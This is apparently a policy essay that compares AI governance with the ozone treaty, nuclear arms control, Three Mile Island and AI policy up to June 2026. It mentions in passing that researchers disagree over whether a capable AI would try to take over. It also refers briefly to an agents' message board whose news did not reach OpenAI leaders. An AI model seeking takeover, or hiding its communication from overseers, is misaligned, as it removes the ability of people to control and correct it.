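World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Levels in the atmosphere fall much more slowly because the chemicals last for decades. Over Antarctica, they peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole.

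The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. In 2026, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica made the hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. A NASA scientist quoted by NOAA (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

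The last full international assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, reports that NASA's more recent estimate for the Antarctic hole is the 2070s. Both estimates assume that countries keep enforcing the Protocol. The Protocol was an adequate response because it has greatly reduced the larger danger and lasted for almost forty years, even though the hole will take decades more to close.

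Enforcement has been good but imperfect. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. At the November 2026 meeting the parties couldn't agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

A larger leak is legal, because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they expected the use to shrink and very little to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research showing that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes instead of the expected 0.5%. At current rates, these emissions could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

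### Whether anybody wanted CFCs

Sotala recalled Sandberg giving CFCs, chemical weapons and human cloning as examples of things that were easy to ban because hardly anybody wanted them. If that is true of CFCs, we can learn little about AI from the Montreal Protocol.

Taken literally, the objection is wrong about CFCs. Benedick points out that businesses in the 1980s were finding new uses for them in thousands of products, from electronics and refrigeration to pharmaceuticals, and that powerful interests opposed controls. But Sotala included CFCs because equally good alternatives could replace them. This version of the objection is much stronger, since people wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and didn't care which chemical was used.

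The history of the ban fits the stronger version quite well. Aerosols went first because they were easiest to replace. Patients with asthma kept their CFC inhalers for years after CFCs had gone from new refrigerators, and American strawberry growers won exemptions for methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, for more than a decade after its official phase-out. But the treaty also helped produce the substitutes, which the objection treats as luck. Most of them weren't on the market in 1987, and companies invested in them because the treaty guaranteed buyers. So a government can sometimes restrict something dangerous before a good alternative exists, as long as engineers have a plausible route to one.

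It is hard to say what could replace frontier AI. A hospital that wants to read scans faster may be just as happy with a specialised system that can't do anything else. Many businesses could also keep using the models they already have, so a limit on training more capable ones might harm them less than it first appears. But a company that wants to replace most of its staff, or a government that wants an advantage over its rivals, wants the most capable system for the same capabilities that make it dangerous. Getting such a government to accept a limit would be more like arms control than like replacing the CFCs in refrigerators.

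### What AI has in common with CFCs

Frontier AI also has few producers, and they depend on chips that only a few countries can make. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to non-members, much as members of the Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members, though this would work less well against a country that can make its own chips. They could offer poorer countries cheap access to AI systems in return for joining. They could also copy the Protocol's rules for revision almost word for word.

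The companies' position is more mixed. Amodei's proposal for a law that binds his competitors as well as Anthropic resembles DuPont's move in 1986. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and DuPont could sell the replacements to the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from frontier models, and one of OpenAI's founders has helped fund a campaign against regulation.

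There is no proof of danger from AI comparable to the ozone proof of March 1988. Molina and Rowland described a chemical mechanism that other scientists could test step by step, and aircraft flying into the hole found the chlorine compounds where the theory predicted. AI researchers can study how today's models misbehave, but they still disagree about whether a much more capable system would try to take over. Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Scientists can find a banned gas by sampling the air thousands of kilometres from the factory, whereas inspectors would probably need access to a data centre to know what it was training.

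A country may also gain less by acting alone on AI than on ozone. Each ton of CFCs that the United States gave up protected Americans a little, whatever other countries did. But if one country stops building dangerous AI and another carries on, the first may be hardly any safer. This makes an agreement more valuable for AI than it was for ozone, but harder to start.

AI may also leave governments less time. The first version of the Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer, but this did limited harm because the chemicals built up slowly and governments had years to strengthen it. Lifland estimates that a race between AI companies might leave governments only about one year. If an AI treaty took as long after its warning as the Montreal Protocol took after the discovery of the ozone hole, it would come into force more than two years too late.

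## Nuclear weapons from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons are a better test than CFCs of whether states can limit a dangerous technology they badly want. Governments could give up CFCs because other refrigerants could replace them, but a government that fears a nuclear-armed rival has no substitute for the bomb.

Governments had two major warnings about nuclear war. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people and making it clear that a war in which both sides had such bombs would be far worse. The bombings led to a failed negotiation and an arms race. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The thirteen-day crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war and led to treaties.

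### The Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima quickly led people to take radical ideas seriously. By March 1946, a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, had written a plan to take the dangerous parts of atomic energy out of national control. Under the plan, described in Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still run power stations under its supervision. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because the same plant can make material for a reactor or a bomb, and an inspector can't see which a government intends. If the authority alone could own such plants, finding one in national hands would be enough to prove a violation. The United States would hand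 over its bombs in stages.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he proposed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no right of veto in the Security Council. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, long before the Americans gave up anything important. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws.

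The first step each side proposed would have left the other exposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed a great deal about Soviet weaknesses.

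Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal very much. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Two senior American science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but most officials expected the American monopoly to last much longer. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States began a new series of nuclear tests in the Pacific. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have stopped it.

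The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have prevented this. They think preventing it would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945.

Hiroshima also led the Soviet Union to speed up its nuclear weapons programme and Britain to restart its own, because both had seen what the bomb could do. A warning about a powerful technology can easily have this effect, since the event that shows how dangerous the technology is also shows rivals how useful it might be.

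### Agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, a permanent teletype link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

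The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in July 1968. Under it, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear material.

| Warning | Binding rule | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 18 years 2 months |
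| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 11 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 7 years 4 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | First limits on American and Soviet missiles | October 1972 | 9 years 11 months |

(Congress did pass a law on atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima, but it settled who would run the American bomb programme, not whether there should be one. A treaty of 1959 banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, where neither superpower was testing.)

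Governments were slower than the eleven months for the test ban suggest, because the treaty was also a response to an older warning. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force, and the fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. Talks on ending tests began the next year, according to the State Department's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty took nine years and seven months from the date of that accident.

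The nuclear powers also tried a voluntary pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years from late 1958 while they negotiated, though France tested its first bomb during the pause. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed within weeks. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. The AI companies' pledges to pause weakened for a similar reason.

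The Cuban missile crisis had even less to do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had already won UN resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, 1960 and 1961, as the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* recounts. The people who first proposed such an agreement worried mainly about American transfers of nuclear weapons to Germany and NATO, according to FAS's *Fighting Proliferation*. China's first test, in October 1964, made the problem more urgent. The Cuban crisis probably helped, but it was one cause among several.

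### Why the second warning produced more

In 1946 Stalin didn't seem to fear the bomb, and the Americans didn't much fear an arms race. By the end of 1962 both governments had seen how easily they could blunder into a war that would destroy them. Both also feared that other countries would get the bomb. Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) shows that his advisers worried most about China, while the Soviets worried about West Germany.

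A bargain became easier once the two sides were roughly equal, in the sense that each could destroy the other's cities, though the United States still had perhaps eight times as many warheads. A deal in 1946 had to take the bomb away from the United States or stop the Soviet Union from getting it, whereas a test ban put the same limit on both. The remaining inequality still gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

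Disagreement over inspections limited what the test ban could cover. Each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Khrushchev offered two or three, then withdrew the offer. A ban on all tests failed because the two sides couldn't agree on a handful of visits a year. Once the negotiators in Moscow left out underground tests, they finished the treaty in ten days, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. A limit on training AI would be more like a ban on underground tests, because it would be hard to verify without inspections.

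The negotiators could also work quickly because they already had proposals to draw on. Washington had suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement* records that both governments had submitted draft disarmament treaties calling for better communications between leaders months before the crisis. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well. But a ready proposal wasn't enough by itself. Moscow turned down a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961 and accepted much the same idea less than two years later, which is good evidence that the crisis mattered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, and his quarrel with China was getting worse during that time.

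Finally, the superpowers could pressure many of the countries they were worried about. Alberque (2017) shows that they cooperated closely in writing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019) lists eleven countries that experts of the time thought capable of building a bomb within ten years. Five were American allies, and South Korea and Taiwan also relied on American protection.

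Their influence had limits. France and China refused to sign the test ban. Kennedy had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and Pakistan wouldn't join without India, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

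### Fewer nuclear states, more warheads

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. The treaties are part of the reason so few countries have them. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks even the test ban helped, because testing underground costs much more. But Kennedy's forecast may have been too high anyway, since people at the time tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would do so. It is even harder to tell how much the treaties helped prevent nuclear war, since each side's fear of retaliation, or luck, may have mattered more.

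The test ban greatly reduced fallout, which may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, but it did very little to limit the arms race. To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban faded once the most visible tests had stopped. By reducing fallout, which had frightened people most, the treaty thus made it easier to neglect the arms race.

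Enforcement was also lenient. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), American officials noticed apparent Soviet violations, but under a "gentlemen's agreement" neither side publicly criticized the other.

The world had nearly 30,000 warheads in 1962 and about 70,000 in 1986. Later treaties and the end of the Cold War brought the number down to 12,187 by 2026. That figure comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as AFP reports in *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. The institute expects the number to rise again in the coming years.

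The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, according to the text that China and Russia released. An analyst told Cole (2026) for *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations.

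Governments therefore responded fairly well to the spread of nuclear weapons and badly to the arms race. The world has survived that failure for eighty years partly because nuclear weapons stay inert until someone fires them.

### Whether leaders act to save themselves

David Krueger uses the bomb as evidence that leaders can act without a disaster. He points out that governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before any had exploded, and that after the war Washington and Moscow both at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament. He thinks people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are comparing AI with the wrong things, because in most of their examples the politicians' own lives weren't in danger. He argues that once politicians see that AI could kill them too, they will act, and will take it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

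Governments did show foresight about nuclear weapons, but they used it to build the bomb. In 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, explained in a memorandum how an atomic bomb could work, and a government committee agreed with them in 1941. Churchill's government then set up a bomb programme, as Baylis recounts in *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also started programmes before anyone had tested a bomb. The danger their leaders saw was that an enemy would get the weapon first.

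Churchill and Roosevelt also heard the case for restraint in time. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly raised the suspicion that he might be a security risk. Later statements of support for disarmament don't help Krueger's argument much either. Gromyko said forty years afterwards that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

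Krueger reasonably replies that a bomb protects the country that owns it, so building one was a reasonable response to the fear that Hitler would have one. If nobody can control a superintelligent AI, building it first protects nobody, and a leader who believed this would have no reason to race. But a leader who thinks that AI is merely powerful, or that his own engineers can control it, is in the same position as Churchill in 1941. So politicians have to believe that AI is dangerous to whoever builds it, not just that it is dangerous. That claim is more specific, and many experts dispute it.

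Understanding the danger may not be enough either. In September 1961 Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that a nuclear war could kill them and most of their citizens, yet both resumed testing. They reached their first agreements only after the Cuban crisis. That crisis was a near miss that killed very few people, which suggests that leaders can act without a catastrophe but may need a bad fright first. Krueger expects less harmful warnings of this kind to help with AI.

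## The reactor accident at Three Mile Island

The Cuban missile crisis frightened two governments into limiting their own weapons. Private companies control most AI, so a closer comparison may be the American nuclear power industry, which was frightened by the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected every reactor, so the accident also shows what can happen when a warning reaches officials who have the staff and legal powers to respond.

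### A stuck valve

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main water pumps failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel was still giving off heat. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but then stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and none showed how much water covered the fuel. The system was losing water fast, but the operators thought it had too much. They cut off most of the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

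Very little radiation escaped. The reactor held 66 million curies of iodine-131, and fewer than 20 got out, according to the NRC's own history of nuclear regulation. The 2 million people nearby received about 1 millirem on average, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. On the usual assumption of one extra fatal cancer for every 2,000 people who receive one rem each, the accident would kill about one person. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, reports that Pennsylvania kept a registry of more than 30,000 people who lived within five miles and found no unusual health trends in 18 years.

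The accident was still a warning event, because the NRC and the industry had thought a meltdown almost impossible. They had worried mainly about a large pipe bursting, but a small fault and some understandable mistakes wrecked the reactor. The accident was a warning rather than a disaster because the containment building around the reactor held. American regulators had required such buildings long before 1979, without waiting for a disaster, which supports the needed-now view.

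President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported seven months after the accident. It found that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but that their training was poor, their procedures were confusing and more than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes. It also found that the company lacked the expertise to run the plant, and that the NRC had focused so much on licensing and large equipment failures that it neglected the people in the control room. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five posts and gave the chairman more power.

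An earlier warning came in September 1977 from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged the company to send other plants clearer instructions, but it hadn't done so by March 1979. The near miss didn't help prevent the accident because the lesson didn't reach Three Mile Island in time, much as news of the agents' message board didn't reach the OpenAI leaders who needed it in 2026.

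### What the regulator changed

The NRC stopped granting operating licences. In February 1980 it began allowing new plants to load fuel and test at low power again, and that August it granted the first new full-power licence. In the meantime it wrote stricter requirements for training and testing operators, encouraged the use of simulators, and had companies reassess their control rooms. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry, so that another malfunction like the one at Davis-Besse wouldn't go unnoticed.

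The accident had also shown that nobody was ready for an evacuation. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, many because of reports that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The bubble couldn't have exploded, because there was too little oxygen. In November 1980, 19 months after the accident, a new rule took effect that required every plant to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles.

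The NRC could move this fast partly because it already had the legal power to refuse a licence. The American government can review frontier AI models only with the developer's consent. But the NRC's legal power didn't always make it act quickly. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a seven-hour fire that nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The NRC did not issue its binding rule on fire protection until November 1980.

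### The industry's own inspectors

Kemeny's commission told the industry that it "must dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations" and should police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, less than nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police those standards.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest account of how INPO works, having studied it in 2010 as a model for oil companies. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for a year and a half or more, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant, and watched its operators handle emergencies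 on a simulator. INPO paid its staff as well as the industry did, which government agencies rarely can. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or slightly less than $1 million per reactor.

INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough to shut it down). Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The grades also affected what a utility paid the industry's mutual insurer, which could withdraw cover from a company that left INPO.

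INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, but this can leave the public without safety information. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC didn't issue a public safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry privately.

The safety record improved a great deal. According to James Ellis, a former head of INPO, plants went from running 63% of the time to 92%, the typical number of emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. No American power reactor has melted down since. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to keep reactors running.

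There was at least one very close call, again at Davis-Besse. In 2001 NRC inspectors suspected corrosion and prepared an order to shut the plant down, but senior officials held off, partly to spare the owner's finances. A few months later workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor vessel, as SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts. Neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented the damage, although the NRC had every power it needed to do so.

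### Whether INPO needed a regulator to fear

No law created INPO, yet the NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This seems to be strong evidence that AI safety doesn't need governments, but Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the utilities acted because of a law, the Price-Anderson Act, which had made them one another's insurers. After a large accident at any plant, the Act requires the owner of every reactor to help pay the claims, so each utility had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants.

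This is a good explanation of why the utilities cooperated, but Price-Anderson is a federal statute. If it led to INPO, then INPO exists because a government made companies share the cost of accidents. The utilities also had more to lose than those payments. Another meltdown might have led the NRC to close all their reactors, and a utility can't run a reactor without a licence.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. From December 1984 INPO reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. It sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the company didn't fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's peer pressure had failed for more than two years, but it worked once the shutdown stopped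 the plant from making money.

The American chemical industry started its own self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after the leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but they assessed themselves, and the trade association had never expelled anyone for falling short. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms up to 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that INPO did better because the NRC's regulatory power backed it up.

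They are cautious about this because the industries differed in other ways. There were far fewer nuclear utilities, and they hardly competed. Most were regional monopolies whose prices state officials approved, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a careless one. There are also few AI companies, but they compete fiercely, no law makes them pay for one another's accidents, and no American agency can take away their licence to operate. If they founded their own version of INPO, it would probably be more like Responsible Care than INPO. Antitrust law might also restrict it, since that law already limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

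Self-policing can also weaken the regulator it depends on. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 Nieh defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Yet only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, and most of the newcomers have never built a reactor. An industry that polices itself because of a scare may find it hard to recruit companies that didn't live through that scare.

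### The charge of overreaction

Critics say the response to Three Mile Island did more harm than the accident. They argue that frightened officials made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year.

Reactors became much more expensive, but much of the rise came before the accident. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts got its operating licence in 1960, four years after its owners applied to build it, and cost about $220 per kilowatt of capacity. Seabrook in New Hampshire took 17 years, until 1990, and cost more than $5,200 per kilowatt, about five times as much after inflation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the American reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. Their costs rose by about 23% a year after inflation. Reactors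 still under construction in 1979 generally cost even more, though the annual rise was smaller.

Reactor orders also fell before the accident. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. They had already cancelled dozens of reactors, and they never finished any they ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the accident the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in nine years, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1980 to 19% in 1990. So the accident didn't end the boom, though it probably made a revival harder. Soon after the accident, one survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new plants than supported it.

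Some rules went wrong. The NRC couldn't make states take part in evacuation planning, so a governor could block a finished plant by refusing to plan. New York did this to Shoreham, on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to run it. Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, until the NRC decided in 1988 to assume that state officials would help in a real emergency. Utilities also complained that detailed instructions distracted them from the most serious risks. The NRC didn't correct this excess until 2000, 21 years after the accident, when it adopted a system that concentrates on risk and measured performance, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026).

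The harm from coal is easier to estimate than the number of reactors that the scare prevented. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimate that air pollution from European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. A large reactor of that period might have produced nearly 6 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would have killed about 140 people a year. If the scare stopped even ten reactors that utilities would otherwise have finished, replacing them with coal would have killed more people every day than the accident is likely to kill in total. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimate that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

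Severnini (2017) found a more direct example. In 1985, under the stricter oversight that followed Three Mile Island, the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two nuclear plants over safety problems, and its coal plants made up the lost power. Babies born in the places where coal pollution rose most were about 5% lighter. One of the plants was Browns Ferry, where the candle had started the fire, so closing it may have been reasonable, but the added pollution harmed different people from those the closure protected.

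A response can therefore be inadequate by doing too much as well as too little. If it reduces one danger but leads people to turn to something more dangerous, it hasn't made them safer. By that test, better training, the study of small faults and INPO's inspections were adequate, since they made reactors safer and kept them running, but letting a governor veto a finished plant was not. With AI, a rule that stopped careful developers and left careless ones alone could make the same mistake. A reactor accident can ruin a region, so it makes sense to weigh it against deaths from coal smoke. But if AI could kill everybody, a government could overreact quite badly and still do less harm than by failing to act.

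### Chernobyl and the two conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which the operators had switched off safety systems. It had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, and radioactive material spread across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first requires a country to notify others promptly of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, and to say when, where and what happened. It took effect in October, sooner after its warning than the hotline agreement that followed the Cuban missile crisis. The second sets out how countries ask for and offer help, but doesn't oblige anyone to give it. Diplomats could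 work quickly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, and because neither convention required anybody to change a reactor. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, such as the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write, and it has no penalties. The AI executive who told Stuart Russell that governments would step in after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" may be right, but the conventions adopted in the months after Chernobyl covered reporting accidents and helping after them, not preventing them.

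## AI policy before any disaster, from ChatGPT to June 2026

By June 2026, people had used AI for fraud and hacking, and chatbots had given dangerous advice, but no AI system had caused anything that governments and the public widely recognised as a disaster. Government action on AI safety up to then is therefore a direct test of the needed-now view, which is true only if governments sometimes act without a disaster and their actions last.

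### Summits and institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Politicians saw what AI could do without anybody being hurt, and warnings soon followed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. China's rules on generative AI took effect that August, though they mostly covered what content chatbots could produce.

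In November 2023 Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to research, cooperation and another summit, but required no restrictions. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met ten AI companies and agreed that working together on testing was important, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

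Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at about the same time. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before their release and has more than £15 million for research grants. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2030. This funding is steady, though inflation will reduce its value, and the ministry plans to give the national weather service six times as much over the same four years.

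The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its job. In August 2024 the institute had announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it later renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. It would evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them of unreleased models. Every test depended on the developer's consent, though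 developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. They had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too, but nobody needed permission to train or release a model.

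President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but hadn't finalized it. Three weeks after the revocation, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

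A president can issue an executive order quickly because Congress doesn't have to vote on it, but a new president can cancel it just as quickly. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research has the same weakness. A law would have been harder to undo, but by June 2026 Congress had not passed one on the safety of frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Trump tried again to limit state regulation that December, with an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. He couldn't repeal those laws himself, and the White House didn't oppose all of them. In May 2026 it let OpenAI go ahead with a campaign for state rules, according to Semafor.

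### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT didn't fit this approach because people could use it for almost anything, so lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace these duties with codes of conduct, but failed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release. Its strictest duties for developers apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, is presumed to do.

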